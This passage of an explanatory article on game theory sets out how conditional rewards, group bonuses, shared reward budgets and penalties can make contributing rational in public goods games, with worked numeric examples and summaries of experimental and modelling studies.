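# Conditional rewards in public goods games: when paying contributors makes contributing rational

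## The public goods game and the gap a reward must close

A public goods game is a model from game theory in which each member of a group chooses whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and every member receives an equal share, whether or not they paid. If everyone pays, everyone gains, but each member would earn even more by keeping their own money and collecting a share of what the others put in. Economists call this free riding. They use the game, on paper and in the laboratory, to study how groups pay for things that also benefit people who have not paid, such as clean air, national defence or a trade union's wage agreement.

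A conditional reward is a payment that a member receives only by contributing. If it is large enough, it can make contributing the better choice for a member who wants only to earn as much as possible. How large it must be depends on how much the member loses by contributing when there is no reward.

### The rules

In a public goods game, each of n players either contributes, at a cost c, or free rides at no cost. The contributions are multiplied by a number r, and all n players share the result equally. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, set up the game this way and require r to lie between 1 and n.

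Suppose four players (n = 4) can each contribute 10 (c = 10) to a pot that doubles (r = 2). If all four contribute, the pot doubles from 40 to 80 and each player receives 20, a net gain of 10. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 0. If three contribute and one does not, the pot doubles from 30 to 60 and each of the four players receives 15. The free rider gains the full 15, while each contributor gains 5.

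Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993) describes almost the same game as an experimenter might run it. Four undergraduates sit at a table with 5 dollars each. Without talking, each puts between nothing and 5 dollars into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the money, doubles it and divides it equally among the four. The players can give part of their money instead of all or none of it, but every dollar works the same way, returning 50 cents to the giver and 1.50 dollars to the other three together.

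### Why free riding pays

A player in the example with c = 10 does not know what the other three will do, but only the number who contribute matters, so there are four possibilities.

| Others who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free riding | Loss from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Free riding earns a player more than contributing in every row, so it is the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do. Learning that all three others will contribute raises the player's expected earnings but gives no reason to contribute.

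A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Four contributors are not in a Nash equilibrium, since any one of them could switch to free riding and earn 15 instead of 10. Two contributors and two free riders are not in one either, since each contributor earns 0 and would earn 5 by switching. Four free riders are in one, because a player who starts to contribute alone pays 10, gets 5 back and ends at −5 instead of 0. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026) point out in *Awareness in collective decision-making* that this is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and that it is a poor one for each player as well as for the group, since each would earn 10 if everyone contributed.

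In this game, dominance and Nash equilibrium lead to the same prediction, because when every player has a dominant choice, the only equilibrium is for all of them to make it. With rewards, the predictions can differ. A scheme may make contributing the better choice only for players who expect enough others to contribute. A group of contributors can then be in a Nash equilibrium even though contributing is not dominant for anyone.

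### The gap

The last column of the table holds the same number four times, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose that k of the other players contribute. A player who joins them receives a share of k + 1 contributions and pays c, which comes to rc(k + 1)/n − c. A player who free rides receives a share of k contributions, rck/n. Subtracting the first amount from the second leaves the gap:

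G = c − rc/n = c(1 − r/n)

G does not depend on k, because the return from the others' contributions is the same whether or not the player contributes. G is the cost of the player's own contribution minus the part of it that comes back to the player. In the example, the player contributes 10 and gets 5 back, so G = 5.

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, prove the same result for groups whose members differ in the size of their contribution and in their multiplier. Each player's gap still depends only on these two numbers and the size of the group. If one of the four players in the example had to contribute 20 instead of 10, that player's gap would be 10 and the others' would stay at 5. Games in which a player's gap does not depend on what the others do are called additive. Many games are not additive. In the Stag Hunt, which Foster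 and colleagues use for contrast, a joint project succeeds only if both players take part. Taking part is profitable if the other player does too and loses money otherwise, so no single number measures the temptation to stay out. The effect of a reward is easier to work out in the public goods game because a single number measures the temptation not to contribute.

A reward has to make up for what a player gains by free riding if it is to change the decision of someone who compares their own two options. This gain is smaller than the free rider's lead over the contributors. When one player free rides on three contributors, the free rider earns 15 and each contributor earns 5, a lead of 10. The free rider would have earned 10 by contributing, so the reward has to make up for only 5. The other 5 of the lead is each contributor's lost share of the missing contribution.

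The free riders' lead matters more if people copy whoever is doing well. Duong and Han model a population of N people who meet in randomly drawn groups of n. On average, free riders earn c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))) more than contributors, a formula that also appears in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026). With the numbers of the example, the difference is 10 in a population of four, which forms a single group, about 5.8 in a population of 20 and about 5.2 in a population of 100. In a small population, free riders meet slightly more contributors than contributors do, because contributors cannot meet themselves. As the population grows, this advantage fades and the difference approaches G.

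Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, call the fraction r/n the marginal per capita return. It is what a player gets back from the common account for each unit contributed, relative to what that unit would have earned if the player had kept it. In the example it is 0.5. As long as it is below 1, contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.

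For a player interested only in money, group size affects the gap only by changing this fraction, the return on the player's own contribution. If the pot always doubles, a larger group spreads each contribution more thinly, and the gap grows from 5 with four players to 8 with ten and 9.8 with a hundred. But if the multiplier grows with the group so that r/n stays at 0.5, the gap stays at 5. With a hundred players, the multiplier would have to be 50. Isaac and colleagues separated the effects of group size and return in the laboratory by holding the return at 0.30 or 0.75 across groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people.

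Foster and colleagues also show how the size of the gap affects players who do not calculate perfectly. In their model, players occasionally compare their earnings with what the other choice would have earned them, and the more they would gain by switching, the more likely they are to switch. If players never switch at random, each contributes in the long run with probability 1/(1 + e^(βG)), where G is the gap and β measures how sensitive the player is to money. With β = 0.5 and a gap of 5, that is about 8 per cent of the time. If the pot tripled instead of doubling, the gap would fall to 2.5 and the figure would rise to about 22 per cent. At a gap of zero it would be 50 per cent. Narrowing the gap therefore makes these players contribute more often, but they contribute most of the time only if the gap turns negative, so that contributing earns more than not contributing.

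### When the game is a social dilemma

The public goods game is a social dilemma, a class of problems whose standard definition comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *Social Dilemmas* (1980). In a social dilemma, each person earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of Dawes's examples, officials in Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. One car makes no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident did better by driving, and a resident who cycled breathed the drivers' exhaust. Yet everyone was worse off with all the cars on the road than with none.

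In the public goods game, each half of the definition sets one limit on r. Free riding earns the individual more only if G is above zero, which requires r to be smaller than n. When everyone contributes, each player gains c(r − 1), which is positive only if r is larger than 1.

Ye and colleagues explain that the conflict disappears outside these limits. If r = 0.8, four contributions of 10 shrink to 32 and each player gets back 8, so the group loses money. Free riding is still dominant, but it is also best for the group, and a reward for contributing would pay people to waste their money. If r = 5 in the group of four, each contribution of 10 becomes 50 and returns 12.50 to the contributor. The gap is −2.50, so contributing is dominant without a reward. At r = 4 a player is indifferent between contributing and free riding, and at r = 1 the group gets back exactly what it put in.

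This analysis assumes that players care only about money. Dawes distinguishes the payoffs that a situation offers from the value that people put on the results, which may include other people's welfare, social norms and their own conscience. Someone who cares enough about the other three players may contribute at a gap of 5 without a reward. Many people do contribute, and Ledyard reports that groups in experiments of this kind generally contribute 40 to 60 per cent of what would be best for the group. Free riding is the dominant choice in terms of earnings, but it is a poor forecast of what four people will do. The gap still shows what a reward has to overcome if nobody can count on goodwill.

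### Selective incentives

The idea of closing the gap with a benefit for contributors alone goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group will not act together to further a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Social scientists then commonly assumed that they would. Olson's encyclopedia article on the same theory, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. A farmer who pays no dues to the organisation campaigning for the tariff still gets the higher price if it passes, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it does.

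Such a farmer can be moved to contribute by a selective incentive, Olson's term for a reward or punishment that depends on whether a person bears their part of the cost. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. Professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. Many American farm organisations gained most of their members through cooperatives and insurance companies, which took the dues out of the rebates they paid to farmers. In Olson's account, the political campaign is then a by-product, because members join for a benefit they could not otherwise have, and their dues also pay for the lobbying.

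Olson also wrote in a footnote that the incentive must be worth more to each individual than that individual's share of the cost. For the large groups Olson had in mind, this is nearly the same as the condition that follows from the game. In a group of a thousand whose pot doubles, someone who contributes 10 gets back 0.02, so the gap is 9.98 and the benefit must be worth almost the full cost. In a group of four, the contributor gets back 5, so any benefit worth more than 5 is enough. Olson also described the opposite case, the "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains enough from the public good to pay for it alone. A player gains that much when r is larger than n.

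Both conditions treat the value of the benefit as fixed, but it may depend on the rules for paying it. If contributors split a prize, for instance, each one's share shrinks as more people contribute, while the gap stays the same. Whether a benefit makes contributing rational therefore depends on the payment rule as much as on the amount offered.

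## A fixed reward for each contributor

The simplest payment rule gives every contributor the same amount, s, whatever the others do. A sponsor outside the group promises and pays these rewards. A free rider gets nothing from the sponsor but still receives a share of the pot.

### The condition

The reward adds s to a contributor's earnings and nothing to a free rider's, while the loss from contributing stays at G however many others contribute. Contributing therefore earns more than free riding by

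s − c(1 − r/n) = s − G

Contributing is the dominant choice exactly when

s > c(1 − r/n)

Whatever the others do, contributing earns more if the fixed reward s is above the gap, and free riding earns more if s is below it.

In the example with four players, a contribution of 10 and a pot that doubles, the gap is 5. With a reward of 6, a player's earnings are as follows.

| Others who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free riding | Gain from contributing |
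|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 1 |

Even a player who expects nobody else to contribute does better by contributing. The only Nash equilibrium is now for all four players to contribute and earn 16 each, whereas without the reward it was for nobody to contribute and everyone to earn 0.

A reward of 4 does not change the equilibrium, in which no one contributes. A lone contributor ends at −1, and a player whose three partners contribute earns 14 by joining them and 15 by free riding. Although 4 is close to the break-even reward of 5, players who compare their earnings exactly still free ride, as they would with a reward of 1.

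### A reward equal to the gap

With a reward of exactly 5, contributing and free riding earn the same in every row. Since nobody can gain by switching, each of the 16 possible combinations of choices is a Nash equilibrium, including the one in which nobody contributes. Any other motive, however small, then decides what a player does, such as liking the project or finding it a nuisance to pay. Adding a cent to the reward makes contributing the better choice for players who compare earnings exactly.

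Players who make mistakes need a reward further above the gap to contribute reliably. In the model by Foster and colleagues, a fixed reward s leaves the game additive, so G − s can replace G in the formula for how often a player contributes, 1/(1 + e^(βG)). With β = 0.5, the players in the example contribute 50 per cent of the time at a reward of 5, 62 per cent at 6 and 92 per cent at 10. Raising the reward from 5 to 5.01 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. To bring these players to 90 per cent, the sponsor has to pay about 9.40. Rewards below the gap also increase contributions. At a reward of 4, these players contribute about 38 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent with no reward.

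### Group size

If the pot always doubles, the gap grows with the group, from 5 with four players to 9.80 with a hundred, so the reward must grow too. A reward of 6 works for four players, but it leaves five players indifferent, and with six or more, free riding is dominant again. The gap never reaches 10, because a contributor always gets something back, so a reward of 10, the full cost of contributing, is always enough. If r/n stays fixed instead, the same reward works for any group size.

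These figures hold for players who care only about money. To see how much people respond to the gap, experimenters have changed the size of the group without paying any rewards. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), who call the gap the temptation, gave 820 online participants 20 tokens each for a single round. When the multiplier stayed at 1.6, a player who kept all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gained 12 tokens in a group of four, 18.4 in a group of 20 and 19.2 in a group of 40. Average contributions were 13.6, 11.0 and 12.7 tokens. Only the difference between groups of four and 20 was statistically significant, even though the gap was widest in groups of 40. When the return on each token stayed at 0.4, which kept the gap constant, group size had no significant effect on contributions.

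Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, used the same setup as the running example, with amounts in cents. Four people had 10 cents each, and everyone received half of whatever the group put in. Other participants played in groups of forty with the same return, so the gap between a full contribution and what the contributor got back from it was 5 cents in both. The larger groups contributed significantly more.

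In their other game, a player could pay 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents that the other players shared. The person who paid got none of it back, so the gap was the full 10 cents whether there were two players or eleven. Because the gap did not change with group size in either game, a sponsor facing players who care only about money would have had to promise each contributor the same reward in small and large groups. Without a reward, however, larger groups cooperated more in the first game and less in this one.

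Barcelo and Capraro explain this by the payoff from full cooperation. In the public goods game, full cooperation paid each member 20 cents in a group of four and 200 cents in a group of forty, while cooperating cost 10 cents in both. In the other game it paid 30 cents in groups of both sizes, but the larger group needed more cooperators to reach that sum. Cooperation therefore rises with group size if the multiplier grows in proportion to the group and falls if the multiplier stays constant, so the effect must change sign somewhere between these two cases. Barcelo and Capraro treat the surplus from full cooperation as a reward that an institution could provide, and they look for the cheapest sequence of rewards, one for each group size, that makes larger groups cooperate more.

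They did not find the sequence. A year later, Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, returned to the question from the point of view of an institution that wants as many contributors as possible at the lowest cost. They proposed a test case in which the multiplier for a group of n players is the base-2 logarithm of n + 1. This multiplier grows slowly but without limit, from 2.3 with four players to 6.7 with a hundred. They could not tell whether cooperation would rise or fall with group size. They also doubted that ordinary participants would understand a rule containing a logarithm, which makes the case hard to test.

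A multiplier that grows this slowly does little to motivate players who care only about money. With a contribution of 10, the gap that a reward must cover to make contributing dominant would still widen from 4.2 with four players to 9.3 with a hundred, even if more people contributed out of goodwill.

### A bonus for the whole group

A sponsor who raises the multiplier pays free riders as well as contributors. The extra money is a group bonus, a payment to every member that depends only on the group's total contribution. The simplest kind is proportional to that total, with the sponsor adding a set amount to the pot for each contribution.

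A bonus of this kind makes contributing dominant only if it raises the multiplier above n, so that each contribution returns more than c to the person who made it. In the example, the multiplier has to rise from 2 to just over 4, so the sponsor must add just over 20 to the pot for every contribution of 10. If all four players contribute, the sponsor pays just over 80, compared with just over 20 for individual rewards of just over 5 each.

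The bonus always costs the sponsor n times as much as the individual reward. For each contribution, the bonus costs c(n − r), while the individual reward costs c(1 − r/n), which is c(n − r)/n. The number of contributors does not affect this ratio, since it multiplies both amounts. To give a contributor one extra unit through the bonus, the sponsor has to give one to each of the n members. With a hundred players and a pot that doubles, individual rewards for everyone would cost just over 980 and the bonus just over 98,000.

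The extra money spent on the bonus goes to the four players, who each end up with 30 instead of the 15 they get with individual rewards of 5. The combined gain for the sponsor and the players is 40 either way. But a sponsor with a limited budget can afford the individual rewards in many cases where it cannot afford the bonus.

The advantage of a group bonus is that the sponsor needs to know only the total contribution. A town, for example, can measure its air quality more easily than it can find out which residents left their cars at home. A bonus paid only if everybody contributes requires little more information and can cost as little as individual rewards, but each player then has to rely on all the others to contribute.

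*Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) tested group-wide penalties, in which the whole group was sanctioned when one member free rode. These collective sanctions did not raise cooperation overall. When participants could also punish one another, they cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones. Most of them said afterwards that the collective rule was unfair. People may object less to an undeserved bonus than to an undeserved fine, so these results do not apply directly to rewards, but they give no evidence that group-wide incentives make up for being weaker.

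### Unequal players

So far every player has had the same cost. Suppose instead that each contribution brings 5 to every member of the group, and that contributing costs the four players 6, 8, 10 and 12. The gaps between each player's cost and their own return are then 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each contribution produces 20 for the group, more than it costs any player, but without a reward nobody contributes.

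Each player's gap still does not depend on what the others do, so each player compares the reward only with their own gap. As the sponsor raises a uniform reward, the players join one at a time. A sponsor who knows every player's cost can instead offer each player a reward just above their own gap.

| Contributors wanted | Uniform reward must exceed | Total for uniform rewards | Total for personal rewards |
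|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 16 |

A uniform reward must exceed 7, the largest gap, to get all four players to contribute, so the sponsor pays just over 28. Personal rewards total just over 16. To bring in the player with a cost of 12 under the uniform rule, the sponsor has to raise everyone's reward from 5 to 7. This adds 13 to the sponsor's total payment, of which 7 goes to that player and 6 to the three others, who would have contributed without the increase.

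With personal rewards, if the sponsor has to ask the players what contributing costs them, each has a reason to exaggerate. The player whose cost is 6 would collect just over 7 instead of just over 1 by convincing the sponsor that it is 12.

### Returns that change with the number of contributors

The gap can also vary with the number of contributors. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, cite Archetti and Scheuring's remark that nobody had reported a public good with a constant return outside artificial experiments. More often, each further contribution adds more than the last, as when a larger project runs more efficiently, or adds less, as when a need is nearly met. Hauert and McAvoy model this with a multiplier r(k) that depends on k, the number of contributors.

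Suppose each member of the group of four can contribute 10, and the multiplier rises in equal steps from 1 with one contributor to 3 with four. Without a reward, the first contributor pays 10 and gets back 2.50, a gap of 7.50. The gap is 4.17 for the second contributor and 0.83 for the third, while the fourth gains 2.50 by contributing. Both nobody contributing and everybody contributing are therefore Nash equilibria.

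A fixed reward makes contributing dominant in such a game only if it exceeds the largest of the gaps, here 7.50. A reward of 5 makes cooperation easier to reach, but players still have to expect it of each other, because a contributor is better off if at least one other player contributes and worse off if nobody else does. Once all four contribute, they would continue without the reward.

When returns fall as more people contribute, a fixed reward can be enough for the first contributors but too small for later ones. In Capraro and Barcelo's 2015 experiment, a contributor gave up 10 cents and every member of the group received 5 cents for each contribution, up to the tenth. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez describe a similar case in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (2019), in which a hospital needs 50 litres of blood for the victims of an attack and has no use for more.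 In the experiment, the gap between what a contributor gives up and gets back is 5 cents if fewer than ten others contribute, and 10 cents otherwise. A reward of 6 cents would therefore give a group of a hundred players an equilibrium with exactly ten contributors. A sponsor could bring in the other ninety by paying more than 10 cents, but their contributions would not benefit the group.

No one received such a reward in the experiment, which tested how group size affects cooperation when returns have a ceiling. Among 1,195 participants in groups of 3 to 100, the share who contributed rose until the groups had 15 members and then fell slowly. In a follow-up by Pereda and colleagues, each participant made decisions in groups of eight different sizes from 5 to 40, with the ceiling at 10 contributors for half of the participants and at 20 for the rest. This time cooperation rose with group size,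 and the position of the ceiling made no detectable difference. About half of the participants never contributed, which is how players who care only about money would behave. A sponsor could expect to win them over only with a reward above the gap.

### Players who copy whoever earns more

The analysis so far assumes that players compare what they earn with what they would have earned by choosing differently. People may instead copy whoever is doing best. Biologists and many economists base their models of cooperation on this kind of imitation. Getting people to contribute then takes a larger reward.

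Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot, but only the contributors have paid into it. Hauert and McAvoy point out that in any group with both contributors and free riders, the free riders therefore earn exactly c more, whatever the multiplier. If members of a group copy whoever among them earns more, the reward must exceed c, so the threshold in the example is 10 rather than 5.

With a reward of 6, four contributors earn 16 each. Suppose one of them stops contributing by mistake. This player now earns 15, 1 less than before, but the other three earn only 11. If one of them copies the free rider, who earns 4 more than they do, the two free riders earn 10 each and the two remaining contributors 6 each. After one more switch, the three free riders earn 5 each and the last contributor earns 1. Once the last contributor also stops, everyone earns 0. Each player who switched copied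 the most successful person in the group. If players had instead compared their own two options, the same reward would have moved the group from nobody contributing to all four contributing.

A high multiplier does not help contributing spread when players copy others within a single group. If the pot in the example grew fivefold, contributing would be dominant without a reward, but a free rider would still earn 10 more than the contributors in the same group. In Hauert and McAvoy's model of such a group, contributors are always more likely to disappear than to multiply. They describe withholding a contribution as spite, because a free rider gives up some earnings to lower the others' earnings by even more. The proportional group bonus fails for the same reason, since it raises the earnings of contributors and free riders by the same amount. An individual reward above c makes contributors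 earn more than free riders.

The required reward falls if the players meet in groups drawn at random from a larger population and copy people from the whole population. In a population of N people, a free rider has one more contributor to meet than a contributor has. Each player has n − 1 partners, so a free rider meets (n − 1)/(N − 1) more contributors on average, and each of them is worth rc/n. Adding this to the ordinary gap gives

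G + (rc/n)(n − 1)/(N − 1) = c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1)))

Among copiers, a fixed reward must exceed this amount, which equals c when the population is a single group (N = n) and approaches G as the population grows.

In the model used by Duong and Han, copying is imperfect and players occasionally switch at random. At a reward equal to the gap under copying, the population spends half its time with everyone contributing and half with nobody contributing. To raise the share of time with everyone contributing to ω, the reward must exceed that gap by at least

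ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β)

where β is again the sensitivity to money. The table applies this to the example with β = 0.5 and a target of 90 per cent.

| Population | Gap under copying | Reward needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 11.46 |
| 20 | 5.79 | 6.02 |
| 100 | 5.15 | 5.20 |

The margin shrinks quickly as the population grows. A single player who revises their own choice with the same sensitivity needs a reward about 4.40 above the gap to reach 90 per cent. In a population of 20, a margin of less than 0.25 is enough, because free riding can take over only if the whole population drifts against a small but steady advantage.

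This calculation assumes that contributors receive the reward however many of them there are. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) studies an institution that pays only while there are at most t contributors, in the hope that cooperation will then survive by itself. Once payments stop, free riders again earn more than contributors, and people start copying them. To reach the same level of cooperation, the reward must be (N − 1)/t times as large as one that is always paid. In the population of 20, an institution that stopped paying above ten contributors would need a reward of 11 instead of 5.79 to keep the population contributing half the time.

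If some of the money is lost on the way, a reward far above the gap is of little use to the population as a whole. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* measures welfare as everyone's earnings minus what the institution spends, and assumes that each unit spent raises a contributor's earnings by a. The reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the gap under copying divided by a. If a fifth of the money were lost (a = 0.8), the institution in the population of 20 would have to spend about 7.24 per contributor to close the gap of 5.79. In numerical calculations for a similar two-player game, the best reward is zero when players respond weakly to money. Above a certain sensitivity it jumps to a positive amount, and as sensitivity rises further it soon settles near the gap divided by a.

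The evidence on whether people copy others is mixed, so it is unclear whether a sponsor should plan for players who do. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same conflict between cooperating and defecting, with their neighbours in a network. Those who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch to a neighbour's action if that neighbour earned more. This is consistent with copying, but the researchers caution that an emotional reaction to the difference in earnings could produce the same pattern. Participants who could see these earnings cooperated no less overall than those who could not.

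*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* separates the two ways of deciding more clearly by comparing groups that saw only their own earnings after each round with groups that saw only the other members' contributions. Over nine rounds, contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent in the groups that saw their own earnings and from 47 to 29 per cent in the others. Players who see only their own earnings cannot tell who is doing best, so they cannot have been copying the leader. They seem to have learned from their own results that contributing did not pay. For such players, the reward has to close only the gap of 5, not the free rider's lead of 10.

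## A fixed budget shared among contributors

The total cost of promising every contributor a set amount depends on how many people contribute, so the sponsor cannot know it in advance. A sponsor with limited money can instead divide a fixed budget, P, equally among the contributors. A lone contributor receives all of it, and m contributors receive P/m each. If nobody contributes, the sponsor keeps the money.

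Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues (2007), in *The Shared Reward Dilemma*, analysed this rule for players who also play a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. They point out that the reward creates a new dilemma, because it gives people a reason to cooperate, but if too many do, each one's share becomes too small to make up for the cost.

### Two thresholds

In the example, the gap is G = 5 however many others contribute, but the share of the budget depends on them. A player who joins k other contributors receives P/(k + 1), so contributing earns more than free riding exactly when

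P/(k + 1) > G

A contributor's share is largest, at P, when nobody else contributes. If P is below 5, even the whole budget does not cover the gap, so free riding is dominant and nobody contributes. The share is smallest, at P/n, when everybody else contributes, so full contribution is a Nash equilibrium only if P/n is at least G. P must therefore be at least nG, or 20 in the example. Above 20, contributing is dominant.

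With a budget between 5 and 20, a player's best choice depends on what the other players choose. The table shows a player's earnings when P = 12.

| Others who contribute | Share of the budget | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free riding | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 15 | −2 |

A player should contribute if at most one other player does, and free ride otherwise, so two players contribute in equilibrium. Each of them earns 6 and would earn 5 by stopping, while each free rider earns 10 and would earn 9 by contributing. In general, the number of contributors is the largest m for which P/m is at least G. If P/m equals G, each contributor is indifferent between contributing and stopping, so there is also an equilibrium with m − 1 contributors.

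A fixed reward per contributor cannot produce this result among identical players, because it attracts either all of them or none. With a shared budget, a sponsor who has only 12 to spend can get two contributions, which together cost 20 and bring the group 40. Getting all four players to contribute takes a budget of 20 under either rule.

The shared budget has a much larger advantage when returns rise with the number of contributors. In the earlier example of a rising multiplier, the gap falls from 7.50 for the first contributor to 4.17 for the second and 0.83 for the third. A fixed reward that covers the first gap costs the sponsor more than 30 for four contributors, while a shared budget needs to exceed only 8.34. With that budget, the first contributor would receive the whole sum, the second half of it, and so on, and each share exceeds the gap it has to cover.

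At a budget of 8, the same game has one equilibrium with a single contributor and another with four. Raising the budget to 8.34 removes the equilibrium with one contributor. Cuesta and colleagues found similar jumps in their own game. If the temptation to defect against a cooperator is less than half the temptation to defect against a defector, cooperation grows gradually with the reward up to a critical value, then jumps to full cooperation.

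### Contributing with some probability

In the equilibrium with two contributors, any two of the four players could contribute, which gives six possible pairs. Each player would rather free ride and earn 10 than contribute and earn 6, and strangers who choose simultaneously have no way to assign the roles. The game also has an equilibrium in which every player contributes with the same probability x.

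A player is willing to leave the choice to chance only if contributing and free riding earn the same on average. The expected share must therefore equal G. To find it, suppose that all n players contribute with probability x. The sponsor pays out P unless nobody contributes, which happens with probability (1 − x)^n, so the expected payment to the group is P(1 − (1 − x)^n). Each player expects one nth of this. Since a player receives money only when contributing, which happens with probability x, the expected share of someone who does contribute is larger by a factor of 1/x. The condition is

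(P/n)(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x = G

The left side falls steadily from P when x is close to 0 to P/n when x is 1. The equation has exactly one solution if P lies between G and nG, so the two thresholds are the same as before. For P = 12, the solution is x ≈ 0.58.

| Budget | Contributors if roles are settled | Probability of contributing | Average number of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
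| 8 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.6 |

The number of contributors varies considerably around the average. With a budget of 12, all four players contribute about 11 per cent of the time, and none contribute about 3 per cent of the time. A sponsor who needs exactly two contributors every time would have to ask for volunteers one after another.

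In a large group, at least one member almost certainly contributes, so x is close to P/(nG), the budget divided by the amount needed to cover everyone's gap. If the sponsor provides 3 per member and the return on a contribution stays at one half, x rises only from 0.58 in a group of four to 0.60 in a very large group.

Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2015), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, found the same limit in a game where the group gets its public good only if enough people volunteer. Without a reward, the group can get stuck with no volunteers, because a first volunteer would pay the cost without reaching the required number. A shared reward worth more than one person's cost is enough to get the group out of that state, since the first volunteer would collect all of it. But if the reward is only slightly larger than the cost, the group may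 settle on a small number of volunteers, and preventing this takes a larger reward.

### Why the mixture is stable

Nobody needs to calculate x for a population to arrive at it. Biologists and economists describe how a behaviour spreads with replicator dynamics, in which the choices that earn more become more common. Suppose that a fraction x of a very large population contributes and that people meet in randomly drawn groups of n. The fraction then changes at the rate

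dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(P/n)(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x − G]

The square bracket is how much more contributors earn than free riders, which equals the average share of the budget minus the gap. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing, because there are then few people making the other choice to learn from. *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) uses this equation with the budget expressed per head.

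Suppose the budget is 12 and 40 per cent of the population contributes. A contributor's average share is then 6.53, above the gap of 5, so contributing spreads. If 80 per cent contribute, the average share is only 3.74 and free riding spreads. The population moves towards 58 per cent contributors from either side, so that mix is stable. Full free riding is unstable because the first few contributors would each collect almost the whole 12, and full contribution is unstable because each share would be only 3.

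This result depends on people copying others from the whole population. If the four members of a single group copy only one another, each contributor's share has to exceed the full cost of 10, just as a fixed reward would have to, so a budget of 12 is enough for one contributor but not for two.

### Penalties instead of rewards

A sponsor could spend the same budget on penalties, divided equally among the free riders. If each unit spent takes one unit from a free rider's earnings, a lone free rider loses the full 12, and four free riders lose 3 each.

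| Others who contribute | Gain from contributing, shared reward of 12 | Penalty for free riding | Gain from contributing, shared penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 12 | 7 |

The penalty produces the same gains as the reward, but in reverse order. A player does best to contribute if they expect the others to contribute, and to free ride if they expect the others to free ride. Full contribution and full free riding are both Nash equilibria, and both are stable under replicator dynamics. Everyone ends up contributing if more than 42 per cent of the population contributes at the start, and nobody does if the starting share is lower.

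Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, shows that rewards and penalties have the same two thresholds. Below the lower threshold neither has any effect, and above the upper one either leads to full contribution. In between, rewards produce a stable mixture and penalties produce two stable outcomes. In Sasaki's version of the game, contributors get nothing back from their own contribution, so the gap is the full cost c and the thresholds for the total budget are c and nc.

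Sasaki then lets people stay out of the game and earn nothing, and charges participants an entrance fee. Without rewards or penalties, the population cycles, and contributions appear only in short bursts. Free riders do better than contributors, people who stay out do better than free riders because they save the fee, and when nearly everyone is out, a few contributors who find each other do better than those who stay out.

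Once the budget for penalties passes the lower threshold, this cycle leads to full contribution. A population of free riders no longer persists, because its members leave the game. Small random changes in behaviour are enough to bring the first contributors back, and the penalties protect them from the free riders who would otherwise follow. If everyone had to take part, a population of free riders would keep free riding under the same penalties.

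Making participation optional does little to make rewards more effective, and it removes the effect of small rewards. In Sasaki's example, groups have five members, a contribution costs 1 and is tripled, and taking part costs 0.50. With a reward budget of 0.25 per head and compulsory participation, about 11 per cent of people would contribute. The average player would then earn about 0.34 before paying the 0.50 fee, so people leave if they can, and cooperation disappears.

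### Rewarding first and punishing later

With a fixed budget, rewards work best when contributors are rare, and penalties work best when free riders are rare, because the money is then divided among few people. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) looked for the best way to combine the two in the same public goods game as the running example. A sponsor with a fixed budget per group decides what fraction to spend on rewards rather than penalties, and may change it as contributors become more common.

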